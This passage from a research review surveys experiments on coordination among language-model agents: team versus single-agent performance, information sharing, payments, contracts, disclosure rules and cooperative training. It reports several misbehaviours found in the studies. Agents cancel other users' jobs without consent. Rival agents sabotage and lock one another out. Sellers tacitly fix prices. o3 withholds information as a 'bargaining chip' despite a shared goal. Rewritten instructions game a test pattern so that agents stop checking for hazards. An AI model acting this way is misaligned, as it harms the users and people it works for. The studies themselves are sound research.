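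These agents shared a goal, could talk and had no reason to lie. But an agent still has to realise that the others lack a fact it holds, and then argue for that fact when most of them seem to have made up their minds. Hammond and colleagues were optimistic about communication, but one exception they listed was agents that don't realise there is anything to discuss. The hidden profile shows that this can happen even in the middle of a discussion. According to *Consilience*, adding agents or rounds of discussion doesn't guarantee better results. The system also has to decide when to ask for missing evidence, when to challenge a conclusion and when to stop.

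Mythos 5's score suggests that better models can solve much of this problem, but *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports a case where a more capable model did worse. Given the same instructions to maximise the group's revenue, OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result and the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information from their partners even though they gained nothing by it. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the results of models that lacked the skill to cooperate, while small payments for sharing helped those that withheld information.

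### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

The agents in most of these experiments had a single joint task. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead gave each agent its own user and had the users compete for something they shared. Strictly speaking, this is a mixed-motive setting, although every scenario allowed a sensible compromise.

They compared a *coordinator*, a single agent that receives every user's request and acts for all of them, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Agents in a *silent team* couldn't send one another messages, while those in a *talking team* could. The study covered 77 scenarios in four environments:

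- *Shared budget*: 4 to 16 researchers want to run computing jobs overnight, and the budget is too small for all of them.
- *Merge queue*: four programmers each want a fix included in a software release before a deadline, but they share one or two machines for testing fixes.
- *Clinic*: urgent patients phone a clinic that has no free appointments, so an agent has to move a routine patient to make room and then rebook that patient.
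- *Group order*: 4 to 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them has made a particular request.

The table shows the results for two of the five models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

| Environment | What the score measures | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, talking team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, talking team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
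| Merge queue | Value of released fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Group order | Orders that respect the request | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

Teams that could talk still did much better than silent teams in two of the environments. In the shared budget environment, silent teams reached only 7% (Opus 5) and 2% (Sonnet 5) of the optimum, and in group orders they rarely respected the request.

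One of the budget scenarios shows why it is hard for a team to do well. Four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget covers only 100 million. All the jobs start automatically, and if no agent steps in, the budget runs out when they are about a third done, so none finishes. One researcher needs 72 million tokens for tests that will decide a product launch. Another wants ten experiments at 5.4 million each, but says the later ones add less. The other two say their work can shrink or wait. Running all the launch tests and five of the experiments would use 99 million tokens.

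An agent that has read all four requests can work this out quite easily, but a team has to work it out through messages, and at least one agent has to accept that its user will get little or nothing.

### How the talking teams fell short

With the shared budget, many agents did nothing. The share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Sonnet 5, a team of sixteen therefore had fewer active agents on average than a team of four. This failure is the opposite of the double order, because agents left the job to one another instead of duplicating it. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop in activity.

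Other agents were too willing to act. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, because meeting the budget requires cancelling jobs. The group's score doesn't reflect how researchers whose jobs were cancelled would see this. Paliskara and colleagues relied on a Claude model to judge consent and did not check its judgements against people's.

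In the merge queue, for any two fixes that a team of agents released, the more valuable one went first only 19% to 49% of the time, which is no better than a random order. The coordinator put the more valuable fix first at least 97% of the time.

In the clinic, silent teams did at least as well as talking teams for every model except GPT-5.6 Terra, which gained 3 points from messages. Opus 5's silent teams succeeded 81% of the time, while its talking teams succeeded 70% of the time on the same scenarios. Silent agents could still read one another's notes on patients and see changes to the calendar, so they could share information without needing a reply.

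Some clinic scenarios scatter the facts about a patient across several phone calls. For example, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin phones to postpone a routine test. His daughter, who phones another agent about her own inhaler, mentions that he has just started an antibiotic. Under the clinic's rules, he now needs the test that day. But in 57% of the cases where Opus 5's teams missed a patient in scenarios like this, the agent handling the patient already had all the relevant facts. Most often, the team booked the patient for a later day instead of moving somebody's routine appointment.

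In group orders, agents often placed the order before reading a relevant request. For example, four colleagues might have $92 for dinner, and one who can't eat gluten has asked the group not to spend it on an expensive gluten-free dish for him, because two side dishes are enough. Across the scenarios, the agent placing the order had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of completed orders but had seen it in time in only 47% to 67%. Agents that had seen the request respected it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for agents that had not. These messages arrived, but agents often acted before reading them, whereas the danger in Rubinstein's electronic mail game is that a message gets lost.

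### Which remedies worked where

Paliskara and colleagues tried several remedies, but none worked in every setting. In the shared-budget setting, they added a *team lead*, an extra agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. The lead improved results at every team size, whether it controlled all the jobs or only gave advice. With an explicit rule to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

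In the hardest merge-queue scenario, having a lead made things worse. The four fixes needed 130 minutes of testing, but there was only one testing machine and 105 minutes before the deadline, so one fix had to be left out.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Talking team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team told which fixes matter most | 97% | 67% |
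| Team told this, and told to drop the last fix | 83% | 95% |
| Team and lead told this, with the lead dropping the last fix at once | 95% | 96% |

The results in the last three rows come from only four or five runs each, so the differences between them may not mean much. But the agents seem to have needed a priority order more than a leader. The lead in the budget experiment had instructions to spend where the money would do the most good and to decide within fifteen minutes, while the unguided lead in the merge queue had no such instructions. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, naming one agent as chief executive also made little difference.

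Clear procedures worked best in the clinic. The most successful set of instructions told agents never to offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information about a patient whoever it came from, and to book the appointment before ending the call. With these instructions, success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. The last instruction may help explain why messages did harm there, since it tells agents to book first and write to colleagues afterwards.

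Paliskara and colleagues changed the group-ordering system so that an agent couldn't check out while it had unread messages, and tested the change by rerunning orders that had failed. With the check, 73% of Opus 5's reruns and 62% of Sonnet 5's respected the request. In reruns without any change, 45% and 30% did, so some of the recovery was due to chance. Letting only a lead place the order was no better than an unchanged rerun. Written rules against checking out early or altering other people's items helped somewhat, but agents often broke them.

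The teams that overtook the coordinator had an unfair advantage because they received extra instructions that the coordinator did not. In the budget experiment, the request to the coordinator ended with an instruction to do its best for everyone, while the lead's brief included a warning against giving each team an equal share. A coordinator with the same guidance might have stayed ahead.

### When agents cannot all succeed

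None of these remedies resolves a real contradiction between users' instructions. Anthropic gave three agents the same software to rewrite, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about one another. Only one version could be in use at a time. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work and lock one another out.

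This is conflict, since one agent's success ruled out the others'. Communication helped in some runs, because agents that explained their instructions to each other could see that none of them was hostile. They then agreed to a truce and asked a person to decide. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were never settled. A truce doesn't always serve the users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see whose version ran best, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for.

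Sometimes people prefer that agents not coordinate. In Anthropic's simulated market, sellers used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny, even after the researchers removed every direct communication channel.

### What message standards settle

Agents from different companies need a common way to exchange messages. A2A (Agent2Agent), a standard that Google introduced in 2025, provides one. It specifies how agents advertise what they do, send one another messages, and report progress on a task.

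Standards like A2A solve the problem of message delivery, which rarely failed in these experiments. Nearly all the requests in group orders reached the right agent. A2A doesn't make an agent read a message before it acts, keep a promise, or give way to a more urgent job.

Communication also can't guarantee that two agents understand a message in the same way. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that agents mostly write to one another in ordinary language, so unlike conventional software, they can't count on receiving messages in the expected form. Meanings can also drift over several exchanges without an obvious error at any step.

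Stricter forms help up to a point. They would have made Reid and colleagues' booking agent ask about the missing departure airport, but they didn't stop a buyer and a supplier from reading 03-07-2026 as different dates. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) argues that fixed protocols are too rigid for the open world, where agents will meet varied situations and have to work out how to communicate as they go. A reasonable compromise might be to use strict forms only for the few items that cause serious mistakes, such as quantities, units, deadlines and who has the final say, and leave the rest to ordinary language.

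Some rules belong outside a message standard. The check that blocked orders while messages were unread was part of the ordering system, and it worked because no agent could bypass it. A similar check would prevent the two buying agents from placing a double order only if one of them had already announced its order.

### Whether one agent is enough

If a coordinator does better than a team, the simplest remedy for miscoordination is to use one agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested when this is true by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, all with the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

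The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63% (a relative gain of about 81%). One agent could study company filings while others looked at news and operations. In a planning test based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and agents working independently cut the success rate from 57% to 17% (a relative loss of 70%). To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and built it. A team gave separate agents the jobs of researching the recipe, checking the materials and crafting, although only the crafting needed its own agent. Averaged over all the tasks, teams made almost no difference (−0.3%).

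Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*P*,

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. This is zero when *P* = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to the 45%. The position of the threshold is quite uncertain, because the 95% interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The whole model also explains only about 37% of the variation in results it hadn't seen.

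A later version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), reports that the threshold correctly predicted whether teamwork would help in 94% of validation cases from two sets of tasks. It presents the threshold as a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not a universal law. If the rule still holds for current models, which succeed alone far more often, it would favour a single agent for many more tasks. But the newest models in the 260 combinations were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Kim and colleagues report that the arrangements compared similarly on frontier models outside that set. Teams also had to split a fixed computing budget, so a firm willing to pay for more computing may get better results from a team.

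When researchers compare one agent with several, they can also confuse the effects of teamwork with those of access to information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe an argument by Ao and others that if one arrangement has more information than another, researchers can't tell whether its better results come from how it is organised. This applies to *Worse Together*, where the coordinators started with every user's request and each team agent started with only one. Access to information can matter a lot, as the clinic results for GPT-5.6 Sol show. When the facts about a patient were scattered over several calls, its talking teams scored 57% and its coordinator 93%. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the teams scored 93% and the coordinator 97%. But for Opus 5, the gap between teams and coordinator was about as large in both cases.

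This hardly matters for a firm that can choose, because giving one agent all the information is part of what makes a coordinator useful. But users from different organisations may not want to share their requests with a single agent, and they may not agree on who should run it. Paliskara and colleagues also warn that people's agents may have no lead or common instructions when they simply meet in a shared workspace.

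### How much of a measured gain is noise

Language models don't give the same answers every time, so two identical arrangements can get different scores. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) measured this with a customer-service agent that attempted each of 100 tasks twice. Two arrangements used a record of what had gone wrong on the first attempt, and a third did not. The record was empty during the first attempt, so all three should have done equally well on it.

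On those first attempts, an arrangement that used the record and the one that ignored it differed by 10 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the difference was zero. The two arrangements that used the record differed by 18 points in the first run, a statistically significant difference, and by 3 points in the other direction in the second. After combining both runs, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy couldn't rule out a difference of up to 12 points between the two arrangements that were most clearly equivalent.

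They then collected ten published gains from better coordination among agents, and seven were smaller than 12 points. They stress that this doesn't show the gains are false, because the other studies used different models, tasks and measures. The noise also varies a lot. In a smaller test on airline bookings, equivalent arrangements scored almost the same.

Noise of this size can't explain the largest gaps in *Worse Together*, such as 30% versus 64% of the optimum with the shared budget. The advantage agents gained from staying silent in the clinic is closer to what chance could produce in a single set of 100 tasks. But that result comes from many more runs, and the 95% interval for Opus 5 is 9 to 14 points.

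Confirming a small improvement takes many tasks. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate that a firm testing whether a second agent raises its success rate from 50% to 55% would need about 1,565 tasks for each arrangement, or about 1,000 if both arrangements were tested on the same tasks. The customer-service test they used has 114 tasks.

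## Trials of payments, contracts and disclosure rules on language-model agents

Payments work only if agents respond to payoffs, and disclosure rules work only if agents use the disclosed information as the designer expects. Theory assumes that agents do both, and researchers have now tried payments, contracts and disclosure rules on language-model agents. Most of these experiments use mixed-motive settings, where each agent is told to look after its own payoff, but one comes closer to a shared goal.

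### When helping costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds. They start with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks to complete, and each task needs four particular pieces and earns $10,000. A public directory lists who holds what. Asking for a piece is free, and so is sending one, because the sender keeps a copy. Every agent is told to maximise the revenue of the whole system, but each task's revenue goes to the agent that submits it, so sending a piece doesn't increase the sender's own earnings.

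An agent's best policy is to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A program that does this completes 204 tasks. The best of the eight language models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 161, and o3 completed 34. General capability did not predict the results, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

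To find out why models fell short, the researchers automated half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent all the requests, so agents only had to answer them and submit their tasks. In the other, the system answered all the requests, so agents only had to make them and submit their tasks. The researchers also tested two remedies without automation, a written protocol that spelled out the best policy and a $1,000 bonus for each piece truthfully sent. The table gives results as percentages of the 204 tasks, with the reported effects of the remedies converted to the same scale.

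| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Replies automated | With protocol | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 69% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 63% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 77% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | 37% | 33% |
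| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 10% | 7% |

o3 clearly knew how to play, since it reached 95% when the system answered its requests. Its problem was sending information to others. About 39% of its recorded thoughts mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and one described a piece as "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had no such thoughts.

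The test is less clear for o3-mini. In normal play it answered 95% of requests, yet its result fell from 50% to 17% when an automated system made the requests. The researchers count this drop as withholding. But the system asked for every missing piece in every round, so o3-mini may just have handled that many requests badly.

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output but made almost no difference for the two models that already shared freely. An agent that cared only about the system's revenue would have shared without the bonus, because sharing already raised total revenue. Giving agents a common instruction therefore doesn't guarantee that they will act on a common goal, and payments may help even where they should have no effect in theory.

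The results only partly fit the researchers' view that protocols suit models that lack skill and bonuses suit models that withhold help. GPT-5 mini played almost perfectly when it got replies and badly when it had to give them, which suggests withholding, but the protocol helped it more than the bonus did. It may have misunderstood what cooperating required. The experimenters provided the bonus, so the trial tested rewards for helping but not agents rewarding one another.

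Another version of the experiment hid public notices, other agents' revenues and each agent's record of its own earlier thoughts. Seven of the eight models did better, two of them only slightly, while Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15%. The researchers suspect that seeing others' earnings made some models competitive and helped other models keep track of progress. They removed all three kinds of information at once, so it is hard to be sure which one mattered.

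### Whether agents respond to the stakes

If helping has a cost, a payment has to cover it, and the agent has to act on the difference. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with a choice between two tasks. An agent can answer a question of its own and earn 0.35, or it can pay a price *k* to learn which of its teammate's options is unsafe. With that help the team succeeds, which is worth 1 in total. If the helper's share of that is α, helping is worthwhile for the helper when

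α − *k* > 0.35.

With an equal split (α = 0.5), an agent that cares only about its own payoff will help only if the price is below 0.15. Help is worth much more than that to the pair as a whole.

Malenfant varied the share and the price while a scripted partner played the other role. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when helping paid 0.05 less than answering its own question, and always helped when it paid 0.05 more. Claude Fable 5 helped in 98% of the decisions where helping lowered its payoff, even though it could correctly identify the more profitable choice. A slightly larger share would therefore have led Sol to help, but Fable almost always helped without it.

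Fable was less helpful in a fuller version of the game, with models in both roles. It looked for the hazard in 56% of cases when looking was free and in 6% when the price was 0.15, and the pairs never succeeded as a team. A model can evidently seem generous in one version of a task and not in another, so a firm can't measure its agents' generosity once and set payments accordingly.

Some models barely respond to payoffs. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each and let them pay into a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund ended below 120 units, a disaster destroyed everyone's remaining savings with probability *p*. Reaching the target in equal shares leaves each agent with 20 units. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, so the target is worth reaching only if *p* is above one half.

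Four of the five models tested paid in roughly an equal share at every level of disaster risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero. Several models could identify the choice with the higher average payoff but kept paying about the same amount. Telling them that only their own payoff mattered reduced most of the payments at zero risk. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from paying little at low risk to paying its full share at high risk.

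Part of the contrast with Sol may come from the instructions, since Malenfant's agents had an explicit private payoff to compare, while Huynh and colleagues' basic instructions included no goal. Either way, an agent that cooperates regardless of the stakes may be a good partner, but changing the stakes won't change its behavior.

### Repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of making cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. It used four social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by not cooperating even though everyone would be better off if all cooperated. Six models, told to maximise their own points, played in every combination.

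In the study's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and the victim gets nothing. Each arrangement changes the game in a different way:

- *Repetition*: the same two agents meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, so they play five rounds on average. If both always cooperate, each earns about 10. An agent that defects at once, and whose partner then defects for the rest of the game, earns 3 + 4 = 7.
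- *Reputation*: agents change partners every round, but each can see its new partner's recent record.
- *Mediation*: an agent can hand its decision to a mediator whose rule is public. The rule might be to cooperate if both agents have handed over their decisions, and otherwise to defect for the one that has. An agent then never does worse by using the mediator than by defecting itself.
- *Contracts*: agents agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a lone defector has to pay the victim 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the victim with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other agent does.

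Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four arrangements can support full cooperation among rational agents, but in practice the arrangements had very different effects. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows results for a simulated population in which users gradually switched to the models that earned more.

| Arrangement | Average over all models | After users switched |
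|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners included | 23% | not tested |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 32% | not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The longer records did no better than the short ones, and probably a little worse. Agents also often defected against partners they knew nothing about, which gave both sides a bad record from the start.

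The last column is encouraging because competition usually makes agents less cooperative. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for social dilemmas in which players were anonymous and could not communicate. When simulated users copied whoever earned more, larger groups ended up with mostly selfish strategies and low total payoffs. Competition among agents seems to favour cooperation only if the rules already reward it.

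With contracts, the agents chose the payments. Each agent proposed a contract, all of them voted, and the winning contract took effect only if every agent accepted it. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. The gains were not always even. Gemini 3 Flash earned more than it would have if everyone had simply cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes overly nice, got only 56% of the improvement that full cooperation would have brought over full defection.

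In a side test with the stag hunt, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the stag without help. Every arrangement solved the problem except contracts, which failed for GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. An agent has to design a contract, judge the others' proposals, decide whether to accept the winning one and then work out how to play. In the stag hunt, these steps may well be harder than the original choice.

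### Advice from a mediator

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of games, written as 1,535 short stories about high-stakes decisions. Averaged over 15 models, agents chose the action that was best for the pair 57% of the time in stag hunts and 80% of the time in coordination games, where two agents only had to match. Many agents matched by choosing whichever option came first in the text. In a version that stated the payoffs, shuffling the options lowered accuracy by 10.5 percentage points on average.

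Cobben and colleagues then added one of five arrangements to each story and tested six models. The agents could exchange messages, make binding contracts, make contracts with penalties, pay one another, or get private advice from a mediator that coordinated its recommendations to the two sides. The mediator, a correlation device, worked best, raising the share of actions that were best for the pair from 62% to 93%.

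Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points. This does not directly contradict Tewolde and colleagues' results, because their contracts attached payments to actions, whereas these fixed the actions themselves. Fixing actions can do harm in the game of chicken. When models read that the other driver would swerve, they often went straight, and if both did so, they crashed. The share of crashes rose from 6% to 38% with binding contracts and to 26% with non-binding messages.

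Only about one story in seven is a coordination game or a game with no conflict, so the averages mostly describe mixed-motive settings. The experimenters also wrote the arrangements into the stories, so the agents did not have to design a contract or find a mediator they could trust.

### Contracts in ordinary negotiation

Contracts are harder to write for situations more complex than a two-by-two game. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two self-interested agents cross a small board of red and blue squares. Entering a square used up a chip of the same colour, and each agent started with chips of only one colour. In one version, each agent could promise by contract to give the other up to 20 of its own points if it reached the goal. An agent that needed chips could therefore offer its partner a share of the result, with the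 amount decided by the agents.

Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading of chips. Without contracts, agents did poorly on boards where one agent needed help and the other did not. Payments should be most useful on these boards, because the stronger agent otherwise has little reason to help. The six models in the study were fairly old, and each played only with a copy of itself.

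*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested agents that had to agree on a contract, for example for catering, and then decide whether to keep it. When events were predictable, they usually reached agreements that benefited both sides. In one highly unpredictable setting, only three of nine pairings of models did, and a simple rule-based negotiator outperformed the agents. The agents rarely added clauses for changes in circumstances unless instructed to. Some broke their contracts just as consistently when the terms were easier to meet.

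### Training models to cooperate

A developer could instead train the model to cooperate. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) first tried ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding each agent for its own results. The models became greedy in all three social dilemmas tested.

In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 to one agent and 1 to the other. The agent that values the coins more changes from round to round, and neither can tell which of them it is without talking. The agents do best jointly if they are honest and the one that values the coins more takes them all, which gives each agent an average of 50 per round. If both are greedy and demand everything, they get five coins each, for an average of 27.5 each per round.

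Piche and colleagues compared this with two other kinds of training. One rewarded each agent with the sum of both agents' payoffs. The other, called *Advantage Alignment*, strengthens actions that help an agent's partner when the agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt the partner when it has done worse. The agent learns to return both help and harm, without any payments between agents.

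| What the agent learned from | Payoff with an agent trained the same way | Payoff against a greedy agent | The greedy agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| The sum of both payoffs | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

For a firm whose agents deal only with one another, the summed reward is clearly the best of these, but it becomes dangerous when outsiders can join. Even a large model without Advantage Alignment training was easy to exploit. The game used rock-paper-scissors to decide which player valued the coins more, and an agent trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B sometimes told the model that scissors beat rock. The model went along with it. An agent trained against an Advantage Alignment partner learned to cooperate instead.

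The method is not yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and the good results all come from the Qwen 2.5 family of models. When Piche and colleagues tried another model, Olmo 3, all three runs failed. Training also uses information about the other agent's rewards, which a single developer has but competing companies might not share.

Rewarding agents for the team's success can also teach them the wrong thing. In Malenfant's game, automatically rewriting the instructions for a model called Muse Spark 1.1 raised its team success rate from 22% to 100%, but the agents almost stopped checking for hazards. The new instructions relied on a pattern in the practice games, where the unsafe option always had the highest stated value. The success rate fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

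His alternative addresses the credit assignment problem by replaying a game with and without the check and rewarding an agent only for the difference the check made. With this method, Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.8 kept checking and succeeded whatever the pattern. Three smaller models also learned to check but often failed to act on the warnings.

### Telling traders more

Researchers have tested disclosure rules much less than incentives. In the largest trial, *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) varied how much agents knew about one another in three kinds of market. They tested ten models, each instructed to maximise its own gains. Each agent knew its own values. At the lowest level of disclosure, it learned nothing about the others' values. At the middle level, it got rough information, such as which of two goods the other agent preferred. At the highest level,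 it got exact figures.

Erdogan and colleagues distinguish between finding value and capturing it. Information helps agents find deals that benefit both sides, but it also shows each agent how much it can demand before the other walks away.

In one of their trading markets, for example, agent A has two units of X and one of Y, and agent B has one of X and two of Y.

| | Value of a unit of X | Value of a unit of Y |
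|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 45 | 55 |
| **Agent B** | 95 | 5 |

The total rises by 50 for each unit of X that moves to B and each unit of Y that moves to A. Swapping two units of X for two of Y is therefore best for the pair, with a total gain of 200, but A gets only 20 of that and B gets 180. If A instead offers one unit of X for two of Y, A gains 65 and B still gains 85, so the total gain drops to 150. An agent can be sure that B would accept such an offer if it knows the exact values, but not if it knows only B's ranking.

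The table shows some of the results, as percentages of the largest possible total gain. In these tests each model traded with copies of itself.

| Market | Model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
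| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

In trade, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 found nearly the best deals from rankings alone, so exact values could only help them take a larger share for themselves. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 had more room to find better deals. Exact values also led GPT-6 Luna to make more greedy counteroffers, but the improvement in its deals outweighed the harm from these.

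In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. A pair traded only if the buyer offered at least what the seller asked. With exact values, sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less. Suppose a buyer values an item at 90 and its seller values it at 30. If the seller asks 80 and the buyer offers 40, they lose a deal worth 60 between them. Missed trades like this account for almost all of the losses in the table. The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, and trades between them could have produced over 99% of the possible gains.

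Disclosing exact figures also affected how agents divided a fixed gain. When two GPT-5.1 agents bargained over the price of one item with up to four messages, full disclosure raised the share of talks that ended in a deal from 70% to 93%. But the deals became far more lopsided, usually in favour of the agent that made the first offer.

Full disclosure became more useful when good deals were harder to find. With ten goods instead of two, nine of the ten models did better with exact values than with rankings, and GPT-6 Sol did about the same. In the auctions, however, full disclosure lowered results by 5 to 15 points for all six combinations of different models that Erdogan and colleagues tried. Their uncertainty range covers differences between markets, but not how much a model's results vary when it faces the same market twice.

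### How far the trials apply to agents with a shared goal

If one firm owns both the buyer and the seller, the price only moves money within the firm. Agents that care about the firm's total gain nothing by shifting the price, so the auction losses should disappear and the benefit of finding better deals should remain. A test by Erdogan and colleagues supports this. They gave a third agent the goal of maximising the total gain and let it propose trades, which both traders had to accept. This mediator did best with exact values and came close to the maximum. On the same markets, self-interested agents negotiating directly did better with rankings than with exact values. The test fits the theoretical argument for giving full information to agents with a common goal, although the two traders were still self-interested.

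However, the agents must actually pursue the shared goal. o3 used information as leverage in bargaining despite an instruction to maximise everyone's revenue. A firm whose agents behave this way might see some of the losses from disclosure even if it has given them all the same goal.

There is less evidence for peer incentivisation. The simulated learners in Cleanup and the Escape Room learned from experience how to reward one another, but no language-model agents in these trials did. Experimenters set the bonus for sharing information and the shares in Malenfant's game. The agents tested by Tewolde and colleagues and by Wyse and colleagues chose their own payments, but only in a form that the experimenters supplied and enforced. Piche and colleagues' agents learned from experience but could not pay one another.

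The trials of information design also differ from the theory. Erdogan and colleagues compared three fixed levels of disclosure rather than calculating the best rule for each market. Cobben and colleagues' mediator is closer to the theory because it gave each agent a private recommendation. But the obedience condition, under which an agent follows a recommendation only if doing so is in its own interest, does not easily explain the mediator's success. An average of 93% is possible only if the agents mostly cooperated even in prisoner's dilemmas, where cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff. The models may simply have followed the mediator as a trusted adviser, which would help a well-meaning designer but also make the agents easy to mislead.

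Theory can also err in the other direction, by assuming agents will settle on the equilibrium the designer prefers. *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) instead applies a stricter test called *sequential obedience*. The designer imagines giving recommendations one at a time, and each agent must have enough reason to follow its own while counting only on those who received theirs earlier. In a stag hunt, the first hunter could count on nobody, so the message itself would have to give that hunter enough reason to go after the stag. This caution seems sensible, since models chose the stag only 57% of the time in Cobben and colleagues' stories. But none of these trials used a rule designed this way.

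Finally, every agent in these trials read a description of the game and knew that others were playing, whereas the two buying agents have no such description and don't know about each other. If one of them were offered payment for holding back, it would learn that another agent was about to order the same bearings, and that information alone might prevent the double order.

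## Records of working systems

Records of working systems resemble the case of the two buying agents more closely than most experiments do, but are harder to interpret because researchers usually can't replay events with one condition changed. The records include labelled logs of agent teams, long field trials, reports of driverless cars on public streets, and the history of automated trading.

### Annotated runs

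The best-known collection of logs is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe it as the first large-scale empirical study of failures in teams of language-model agents. Cemri and colleagues gathered *traces*, the full logs of what agents wrote and did, from seven frameworks (ready-made software for building agent teams). They based their categories on the failures in these traces rather than on a theory. To check that the categories were clear, three annotators labelled 15 traces independently. Their agreement was 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

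Fifteen traces are enough to suggest that people can apply the labels consistently, but they don't show that a label identifies the real cause of a failure. Cemri and colleagues also built a tool that labels traces with a language model, and their collection grew to more than 1,600 traces.

The list contains fourteen kinds of failure in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares from earlier in the work, when the collection had just over 200 traces.

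| Group | Share of failures | Typical problems |
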